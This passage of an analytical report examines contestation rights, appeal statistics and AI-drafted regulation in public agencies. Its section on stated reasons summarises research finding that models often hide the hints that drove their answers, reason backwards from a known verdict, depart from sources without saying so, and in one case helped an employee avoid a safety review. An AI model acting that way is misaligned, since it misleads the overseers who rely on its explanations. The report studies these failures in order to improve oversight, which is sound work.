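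The UK replaced its own version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the new approach as permission with safeguards, except for decisions that involve special category data, such as health or ethnic origin. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had a meaningful part in it, so an agency should not be able to avoid these duties by having someone merely sign the decision. Decisions on disability benefits will usually involve health data and so remain under the stricter rules. Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* says that a new statutory system for handling data protection complaints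 applies from 19 June 2026.

The Colorado General Assembly's replacement act, *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. Someone who receives an unfavourable decision that AI materially influenced can ask how to correct inaccurate personal data and can request "meaningful human review". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, the training to review it, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence and must not default to that output.

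Under the act, an organisation has to provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and it does not have to correct opinions, predictions or scores. The seasonal worker could have a wrong figure for her March earnings corrected, but not a "high risk" score that the system had calculated from the right figures. The act excludes many fraud-prevention activities and largely exempts health insurers. It lists public benefits among the areas it covers, but it binds only a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights. For the first year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the work, assuming it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post.

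None of these four sets of rights requires an organisation that reverses one decision to check whether the same mistake affected other people, so the sixth step is voluntary unless another law requires it.

### How often people appeal

Some of the most complete appeal figures come from Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Its insurers often require "prior authorisation", meaning they must approve a treatment before they will cover it. The figures are good evidence of how people use appeals. Insurers sometimes use AI to review these requests, but the figures do not separate AI decisions from others, so they are poor evidence of how accurate AI is.

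Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million prior authorisation requests in 2024 and fully or partly denied 4.1 million (7.7%), according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while some 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

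Newer figures, for 2025, are less complete. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) finds that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. That figure covers only six large insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it may not be a fall from 80.7%. Insurers don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can calculate an appeal rate. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected them all or received none.

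Reversal rates also depend heavily on the type of care. The American Hospital Association reports that in 2024 the insurers reversed 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, covers 19 insurers in June 2024 and reports a rate of 95% for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which look after people recovering from an illness or operation. The insurers had denied 12% of these requests, and patients or their providers had appealed 18% of the denials.

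### What a reversal rate shows

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 denials, people appeal 1,000 of them, and the agency reverses 800. It is tempting to conclude that 80% of the denials were wrong. But the people who appealed were not a random sample. Someone with a strong case, or with a doctor willing to do the paperwork, is more likely to appeal than someone who suspects that the denial was correct. The total number of mistakes depends on the 9,000 denials that nobody appealed:

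| Unappealed denials that were wrong | All wrong denials | Share of the 10,000 | Wrong denials that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 8% | 100% |
| 5% (450) | 1,250 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 20% (1,800) | 2,600 | 26% | 31% |
| 80% (7,200) | 8,000 | 80% | 10% |

All four rows fit the same appeal statistics, even though appeals catch every mistake in the first row and miss nine out of ten in the last.

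The table counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and every upheld denial as correct. But a doctor may win an appeal by sending a document that was missing from the original request, and the first decision may have been reasonable without it. Even if this explained half of the reversals, 400 of the 1,000 people who appealed would have received a wrong decision. An agency with these figures has good reason to review how it makes its first decisions.

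To find out which row is closest to the truth, someone has to check denials that nobody appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022) did this with a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After inspectors removed ineligible cases, coding experts checked the rest against Medicare's coverage rules, and doctors read the medical records where necessary.

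An estimated 13% of the denials were for requests that met the rules. This is far below 80%, but it still comes to about 1,600 mistaken denials in one week. Only 3% of all denials were for requests that met the rules and had been reversed within three months. On these estimates, insurers had corrected roughly a quarter of the mistaken denials. In the sample, insurers reversed every mistaken denial that someone appealed, so people had appealed no more than about a quarter of them.

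The 3% estimate is based on a handful of cases. Some of the 13% may have been permissible, because the official guidance did not make clear when insurers could apply stricter medical criteria of their own.

Perhaps half of successful appeals depended on something that was not in the original file, though this estimate compares figures from different insurers and periods. In 2019, people appealed 7.5% of denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. The inspectors' figure for reversals of mistaken denials in their sample is about half that.

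### Appeals against online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act lets people challenge the decisions of online platforms, which use AI for much of their content moderation. In about two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The Commission does not give the total number of decisions alongside these figures, so they do not show what share of decisions users appealed.

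Users can also take disputes to independent bodies, usually for free. In the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Some bodies report much higher rates, partly because they often rule without seeing the disputed post. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded. But Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that in 66% of User Rights' decisions on restricted content, the platform had not supplied the information needed, and that User Rights decided nearly all of those cases for the user. When it could carry out a substantive legal review, it found the platform's decision unjustified in 72.1% of cases.

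Appeals Centre Europe, another dispute body, avoids this problem by reporting separately on cases where it could see the content. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it disagreed with the platform in 59% of those cases. That figure still covers only people who pursued a dispute outside the platform, who probably felt more strongly than most that they were right.

Winning does not guarantee a remedy either, because the rulings do not bind the platforms. The final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta's platforms. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that platforms should cooperate more, but the way they present the data seems unlikely to explain such a large difference by itself. This difference matters for step five because many of Meta's users had reached an independent reviewer who agreed with them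 but could not change the result.

### Why people do not appeal

In 2022, appeal rates in traditional Medicare, which the government runs, were not highest where appeals succeeded most. KFF reports that people appealed 19.6% of denials for scheduled ambulance transport and won 26.3% of those appeals. For certain kinds of medical equipment, they appealed only 1.5% of denials but won 63.9% of those appeals. We would expect the opposite pattern if people appealed mainly when they had a good case. Perhaps only people with unusually strong cases appealed about equipment. Another likely reason is that an ambulance company has many trips at stake and staff who deal with paperwork, while someone who needs a powered wheelchair may have neither.

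Organisations also seem to influence how many people appeal. Among large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, the share of denials that people appealed ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Kaiser is unusual because it generally runs its own hospitals, but patients' willingness to complain probably doesn't differ twelvefold between insurers.

Many people do not know they can appeal. In the same organisation's 2023 survey of insured American adults, about six in ten did not know they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or independent medical expert. Appeals Centre Europe believes that users' awareness of their rights depends partly on how prominently each platform points to the dispute bodies. People who do complain may choose the wrong route. User Rights received 8,749 cases and rejected 4,281 as inadmissible, about half of them because they fell outside the law that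 created the procedure.

Appeals also take time that some people do not have. In one of the inspectors' cases, an insurer refused a woman with endometrial cancer a scan to find out how far the disease had spread. Her provider sent more information, appealed, and got the refusal reversed five weeks after the original request. The inspectors' doctors concluded that the original request had contained enough information. A patient in her position might reasonably pay for the scan herself instead of appealing, and the insurer's statistics would then count the denial as uncontested.

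### Whether reviewers disagree with the machine

A right to human review does little good if the reviewer usually confirms the system's decision. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies can therefore make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan.

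Later experiments had more mixed results. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three experiments they ran in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They found no sign that people followed an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In one experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from a person or a machine. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

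People can follow a machine too much even when they follow it no more than they would an expert. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked participants to judge defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made their judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before forming their own view. The benefits agency could easily apply this result by having reviewers read a claimant's payslips and record a provisional decision before seeing the system's score.

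In these experiments, people checked a recommendation that nobody was arguing against. An appeal is different because someone objects and may bring new evidence. The Medicare figures show that appeal reviewers often reverse an earlier decision, although nobody knows how many of those decisions came from a machine.

If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. In two other American insurance markets without this automatic step, insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, the inspectors suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead insurers to examine their denials more closely at the first appeal. This could help explain the higher reversal rate, but the markets also differ in other ways.

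An agency could test whether its reviewers default to the system's output, which Colorado's act forbids. It could mix some refusals it knows are wrong into their normal caseload and count how many they reverse. Such deference is hard to detect from an ordinary reversal rate.

### Do appeals correct the system?

Eder and colleagues think that individual disputes could improve institutions over time if platforms have the staff and tools to use the feedback. A platform that studies why it loses disputes can clarify its policies, adjust the thresholds of its automated systems and retrain its moderators. It also has a financial reason to do so, because it pays for the disputes. Appeals Centre Europe has found patterns that a platform could act on. For example, it disagreed with platforms in 70% of cases where they had left up content that a user had reported as hate speech.

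Others doubt that appeals reach the most important choices. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020) argue that people need ways to object while developers are designing and training a system, as well as after deployment. One of their examples is Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched some members of Congress to arrest photos in a test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Of those wrongly matched, 40% were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a sensitive use. Correcting each false match would not settle which threshold is acceptable for police work, or whether the police should use the software at all. The paper's argument is philosophical, and it does not measure what appeals achieve.

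In at least one case in the American inspectors' files, a challenge led to a repair. An insurer refused to pay $668 for a man's radiation therapy because its system had not recognised the dates it had already approved. The provider sent a screenshot of the approval, and the insurer paid and reported that it had updated the system. In another case, incorrect programming made an in-network physical therapist appear to be out of network. The insurer discovered this only because the inspectors had asked for the file, and it said the fault might have affected 163 other payment requests. Both faults concerned facts that were easy to check, and neither repair required the insurer to change its goals.

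The overall figures are less encouraging. The inspectors' earlier work found that insurers reversed about 75% of the denials that people appealed between 2014 and 2016. For prior authorisation, the rate was above 80% in every year from 2019 to 2024. The share of all denials that ended in a reversal rose from about 6% in 2019 to 9% in 2024, though one would expect it to fall if insurers were learning from the appeals they lost. Better access to appeals could explain some of this rise, so the increase does not prove that first decisions got worse.

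Appeals may have helped change a rule. The high reversal rates were an early sign of trouble, and the 2022 audit then identified a cause: some insurers were applying stricter medical criteria than Medicare's. One insurer refused a walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because she had received a cane within the past five years, a limit that Medicare does not have. A federal rule that took effect in June 2023 requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where these exist. The audit had recommended clearer guidance on which criteria insurers may use, though other pressure on insurers could also explain the rule.

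The rule applied to coverage from 2024, and that year's results show no obvious improvement. Insurers denied a slightly larger share of requests than in 2023 and reversed 80.7% of the denials that people appealed. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that naviHealth, a contractor that handled half of all requests for skilled nursing care, denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. The inspectors asked the regulator to fix problems with the initial reviews, but the regulator did not clearly agree or disagree.

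Progress may be slow partly because appeals leave the incentive to refuse claims in place. Medicare Advantage insurers receive a fixed amount per patient, so they can gain by refusing care. A benefits agency that has to cut spending has a similar incentive. Suppose it wrongly refuses 1,000 people benefits worth 3,000 each. If 10% appeal and win, it pays out 300,000 and keeps 2.7 million. Its spending figures look better, and its payment error rate may too if auditors count only overpayments.

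On this evidence, individual appeals are good at correcting individual decisions and can expose simple technical faults. Changing a rule or a system's objective seems to require someone to look across many cases, including those nobody appealed. The agency could record why each successful appeal succeeded and, when the same reason keeps recurring, search its past refusals for similar cases. It could also have independent assessors check a random sample of 250 refusals each year. If about 13% of all refusals were wrong, the estimate from that sample would usually be within four percentage points of the true rate. The sample would also include seasonal workers who never knew they could appeal.

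## Whether written reasons make AI-drafted rules checkable

Suppose independent assessors trace many of the benefits agency's wrongful refusals to one clause in its rules: "Income means a claimant's average monthly earnings over the three calendar months before the claim." A seasonal worker who earns mostly in spring and claims in June appears to earn too much to qualify. The agency could easily delete the clause, but the official in charge doesn't know why it is there. It may be obsolete, or it may protect people she has never heard from. She can remove it safely only if she can find out what it was for and which facts it relied on, and if an AI model drafted it, she may have no colleague to ask.

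### A clause and its rationale

The file might contain this explanation: "The clause averages income over three months to ensure a consistent, fair and accurate assessment of each claimant's means." This only restates the rule. The sentence would fit equally well if the clause averaged income over two months or twelve, so it gives the official nothing to check. A usable rationale would look more like this:

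| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To stop one unusual month from deciding a claim. The old rule counted only the last month's earnings, and people paid every four weeks have two paydays in one month of the year. |
| Evidence | In 2,000 past claims, the old rule disagreed with a full assessment by an experienced caseworker in 9% of cases. A three-month average disagreed in 5%. The sample included 40 seasonal workers, and the average was wrong for four of them. |
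| Rejected alternative | A twelve-month average was wrong in only 3% of cases, but a third of claimants could not produce a year of payslips. |
| When to drop the clause | If the tax office starts supplying a year of earnings data, or if a larger sample shows that the average is wrong for more than 15% of seasonal workers. |

The official now knows that going back to the old rule would hurt people paid every four weeks. Two paydays in a month would double their apparent income for that month but raise a three-month average by only a third. She can also see that the evidence on seasonal workers is weak. Four errors among 40 workers are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 4% to 23%, so the agency never knew whether the clause was safe for them. If the tax office now supplies a year of earnings data, she can switch to a twelve-month average and keep the protection. The last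 row also gives any periodic review something definite to test.

### Existing duties to give reasons

The US Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to publish a "concise general statement" of the basis and purpose of most rules that go through public comment. Agencies put it in the preamble, the explanatory text before the rule. Courts can strike down a rule as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency's reasoning is inadequate.

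The leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), was about removing a rule. In 1981 the federal road safety agency dropped a requirement for new cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It had learned that nearly all new cars would have automatic belts that people could detach, and it doubted that these would do much good. The Supreme Court held that this did not explain why the agency had not required airbags, which it had earlier found effective. The agency's reasons for adopting the rule thus showed what was missing from its reasons for removing it. The Court also refused to consider justifications that lawyers had come up with after the decision.

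Written findings can also make a rule harder to remove. In a 2009 broadcasting case, the US Supreme Court held that an agency needs a more detailed justification when its new policy contradicts the factual findings behind the old one. If an agency uses AI to attach 300 pages of findings to a rule, later officials who want to repeal it could have to respond to all of them.

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires EU legal acts to state their reasons. The reasons must be clear enough for the people affected to understand the act and for judges to review it. For a general rule, describing the overall situation and the broad aims can be enough, so the EU could meet this duty without explaining why it preferred three months to twelve. Neither the American nor the European duty requires a condition for dropping the rule or specifies that a person must write the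 reasons.

### AI drafting in the US government

ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with a version of Gemini, Google's AI model. Gregory Zerzan, the department's top lawyer, told colleagues that Gemini shouldn't need more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, and that the department wanted rules that were "good enough". One attendee at a December demonstration recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. According to one staff member, the presenter also dismissed most of what goes into preambles as "word salad". The preamble contains the statement of basis and purpose, so it is the part a later official would most need. A staff member also said that the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule.

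Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has also reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents.

The U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) has an internal AI policy dated 26 August, though its effective date is still a placeholder. When staff use AI for a final action document, a qualified employee must review and validate the results. The policy also provides for a public inventory of the department's AI uses. But it does not require the department to disclose that AI helped write a particular rule, or require a person to write the rationale.

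Under the same policy, the department keeps prompts and outputs for only seven days, except for anything that counts as an official record, which staff must move to a proper filing system. Public comment periods usually last at least 30 days, so the prompts may be gone by the time someone reads a proposed rule and asks how the department prompted the model.

In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), the legal scholar Bridget Dooling points out that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in specific rulemakings, so people who want to challenge a rule on those grounds can't tell which rules to challenge. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that existing law may already require some disclosure, because agencies have to reveal the critical facts behind a proposed rule and explain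 any computer model they use. He concedes that this may not cover every use of AI. Skerry's memo for Public Citizen, *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), proposes a clear label on every document that AI wrote in whole or in part. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking. Two other organisations have sued for records of how the government uses AI to write or repeal rules.

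### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its output?

Researchers call a stated reason "faithful" if it matches what actually produced the output. In a common test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

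In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. In a similar test, reported in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found a rate of 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and only 7% for a DeepSeek model not specially trained in step-by-step reasoning.

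*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The most relevant result for rules is that a keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working notes but in only about 28.6% of their final answers. A published preamble is much more like a final answer, and under the Department of Transportation's policy any working notes that staff don't file would be gone within days.

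Hint tests have limits. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to reconsider a fact that it then reports accurately. The tests also use exam questions with a planted influence, whereas a draft rule is subject to varied influences that nobody knows in advance.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured something closer to what a later official needs, which is whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do in a similar case. They gave 18 models short descriptions of people and asked for judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then tried to predict each model's judgement when one or two details changed, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible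 improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the score is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. Across the 18 models, scores ranged from 11 to 37%. The explanations improved the predictions but left most of the wrong ones uncorrected. The score was only 6% for moral dilemmas, which are probably the task most like a policy choice.

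In about 7% of cases for the leading models, and about 15% for the smallest, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving and killing four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Nobody has tested whether such explanations mislead people as often, but if 7% did, about seven explanations in a regulation with 100 clauses, each with its own explanation, would mislead a careful official.

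Better models may not solve this. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between size and faithfulness among the commercial models. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) did find that larger models explained themselves more faithfully, but also that one way of prompting made explanations more like human reasoning and less faithful.

A model that knows the desired result can also reason backwards from it. *JPO* (2026), which describes a system for predicting criminal judgments, used one model to write explanations for training another. The first model could see each court's judgment, and in early experiments it started from the verdict and justified it. *JPO* then required explanations that reasoned forward from the facts. To test the difference, legal experts changed one decisive fact, such as the quantity of drugs, in each of 500 cases. The model trained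 on the forward explanations was markedly better at changing its prediction to match. An official who tells Gemini which rule the minister wants and then asks for a preamble invites the same backward reasoning.

Models may also misuse the evidence that officials give them. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested whether models would stick to source texts, including ones they might be inclined to reject. In 65.1% of its reasoning on such texts, Claude argued that the source was misinformation and then departed from it. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without saying so. If a model summarising public comments treated seasonal workers' complaints as unreliable, its reasoning might look responsible, and the official might never see the complaints.

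### Testing a reason by changing the prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) develops a more direct check. The researchers look for odd behaviour in a model, form a hypothesis about the cause, edit the prompt to test it and run it again about 30 times. In one case, a model misdescribed the range of numbers some code could produce in 26 of 30 runs. The parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error, which appeared in only one of 30 runs when the researchers replaced them with "a" and "b".

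In another case, a model helped an employee avoid a safety review because its instructions included being "direct, honest, and bold". Someone reading only the model's answer would have had little chance of guessing this. Karvonen and colleagues also tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, but none helped another AI model predict the effect of an edit. A full investigation costs only about $1 to $2.

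The benefits agency could test its clause this way. If the original prompt mentioned that the ministry wanted fewer payment errors, staff could delete that sentence and generate the draft 30 more times. If the three-month average mostly disappeared, the official would know that the sentence had led to the choice, whatever purpose the rationale gave. But she could do this only if the agency had kept the prompt and could still run the same model, and a seven-day limit would usually make it impossible.

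### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

Even a faithful explanation does little to help people correct a bad rule if it makes them trust that rule. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates an AI's answers to eight hard science and maths problems. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for judging them correctly. There were five groups of 25 people, and each group saw a different kind of explanation.

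| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. An argument for the answer made people 5 points more likely to accept a wrong answer but 14 points more likely to accept a right one, so they did slightly better overall than people who saw no explanation. Arguments on both sides seem more useful for catching mistakes, because only they clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers. But each group made only about 200 judgements, so even the gap between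 54% and 60% could easily be due to chance.

Other studies also suggest that vigilance falls as trust rises. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), higher trust in a model's reasoning was associated with lower detection of its errors (a correlation of −0.45), and people often missed errors of omission. A rationale for the three-month clause that left out the 40 seasonal workers would contain such an error. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. This favours a rationale that links each factual claim to a document over one that is merely well argued.

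None of these experiments asked people to check the reasons for a rule. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) is closer in subject, but it tested chatbots' legal verdicts and surveyed law students about using such tools. Meta AI had a confident-error rate of 31.7%, compared with 6.7% for ChatGPT, and often applied the law as it stood before an amendment. Trained lawyers with access to the statute might catch that kind of error more easily than the graduates caught faulty physics. But they might also be more inclined to trust a preamble written in a familiar style.

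### Does it matter who wrote the reasons?

One argument for requiring reasons is that writing them makes drafters think. Ascher quotes Dooling's worry about AI: "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The experiments tested models, so they neither confirm nor refute this for human officials. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on housing policy, found that asking models for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of their choices. The direction of the change depended on the model, and the finding does not show that the choices improved. The *JPO* result is more encouraging, but it came from controlling how the explanation ran from facts to outcome, not merely from asking for one.

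Sceptics reply that anyone can produce reasons for any text after the fact. The evidence strongly supports this for AI models, and it is true of people as well. Officials often know which rule they want before they write the preamble. But a long, well-organised justification used to take weeks to write, so it was at least a sign that someone had spent time on the subject. Now that a model can write one in minutes, it is much weaker evidence of that effort.

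A third view is that people can check a rationale against evidence whatever its source, and the experiments support this view best. Who wrote the rationale does not affect whether the agency sampled 2,000 claims or whether the three-month average was wrong in 5% of them. Karvonen and colleagues treat explanations the same way. They expect many of their own explanations to be partly wrong, and they score predictions only against the measured results of their prompt edits.

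This kind of check can show that a clause has a good justification, but not that the justification was the real reason for it. The difference matters most for the clause's purpose, because a model can gather evidence on four-weekly paydays but only the responsible officials can say what they wanted the clause to achieve. They should write the purpose and the condition for dropping the clause themselves, before any drafting starts. This would also make it harder for a model to invent reasons to fit a finished text. To find omissions that readers tend to miss, the agency could ask a second person to argue against the clause, using the original data instead of the draft.

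Checking also takes time, which an agency that adopted AI for speed may not have. Ascher recommends that agencies avoid using AI where checking the output would take as much effort as doing the work. Suppose Gemini takes 20 minutes to write a preamble containing 200 factual claims, and an employee needs 15 minutes to check each one, or 50 hours in total. If the department can spare her for only one working day, a shorter preamble with 30 claims, all of which she has checked, will be more useful to a later official.

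## Whether people can still do the work when the system is withdrawn

Suppose the evidence convinces the head of the benefits agency that its eligibility system has to stop. About 10,000 claims arrive every week, and under the contract caseworkers can step in to handle them. Whether they can in practice depends partly on how much skill they have kept, and even more on how many of them are left. In real outages, organisations have usually kept their most urgent work going and let much of the rest wait.

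### What a manual fallback consists of

| What the agency needs | How it decays when nobody uses it |
|---|---|
| Trained staff | Experienced caseworkers leave, and their replacements learn only to check the system's output. |
| Authority to act | The payment software comes to accept decisions only from the AI system, so a caseworker can decide a claim but can't release the money. |
| Readable records | Case histories turn into scores and codes. |
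| Written procedures | Benefit rules change every year, and nobody updates a manual that nobody opens. |
| Capacity for the full caseload | Claims increase while the reserve team loses posts in each budget. |
| Practice | Managers postpone drills in busy weeks, and eventually every week is busy. |

One missing part can make the others useless. For example, forty excellent caseworkers can't decide a claim if its history is a string of codes. The decay is also easy to overlook because the agency's daily work no longer depends on anything in the table.

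### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence on fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish centres that had introduced such a tool. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

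Something other than AI could explain the fall in detection rates, because the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted the tool. The Hospitalist reports that once the centres had the tool, they randomly assigned colonoscopies to be done with or without it, so doctors were not saving difficult patients for AI. But random assignment can't make one season's patients comparable with the previous season's. The fall was also larger at centres that had started with higher detection rates. The researchers found this surprising, though we would expect it if some centres had started from an unusually good quarter.

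A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The figures below are the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

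| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times the earlier odds (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure, 0.69, is below that range, so a loss that large is unlikely in the Norwegian group, though a smaller one is possible.

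The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when they worked without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is withdrawn. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the tool than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian trial counted only larger polyps, which are presumably harder to miss.

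Even a temporary loss could be serious for the benefits agency. Its caseworkers would perform worst in the first weeks after a shutdown, when the backlog is growing. The Norwegian averages cover several months without AI, so a short slump might not show up in them.

Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI held steady after an AI tool was introduced. The study lasted three years, however, and doctors gaining experience over that time could have offset a loss caused by the AI.

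Airlines faced this question much earlier. In a 2014 study by the psychologist Stephen Casner and his colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still read the instruments and fly by hand reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. If benefits work is similar, a caseworker will remember how to add up payslips but may struggle to decide which rules apply to someone with three part-time jobs.

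### Experiments with language models

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked on 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar that would give the answer on request. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. The group that had been given the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the group that had not.

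That gap is probably too large. The researchers had excluded people who couldn't solve the easier problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second trial tested everyone's ability beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group also skipped more of the final problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups scored similarly on the pretest, but participants chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect other differences between the people in each group.

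Other results are similar, with exceptions. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who had never asked, though people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also describes a study by Karny and colleagues that detected no later loss of skill. According to the paper, findings like Shen and Tamkin's do not by themselves establish a lasting loss.

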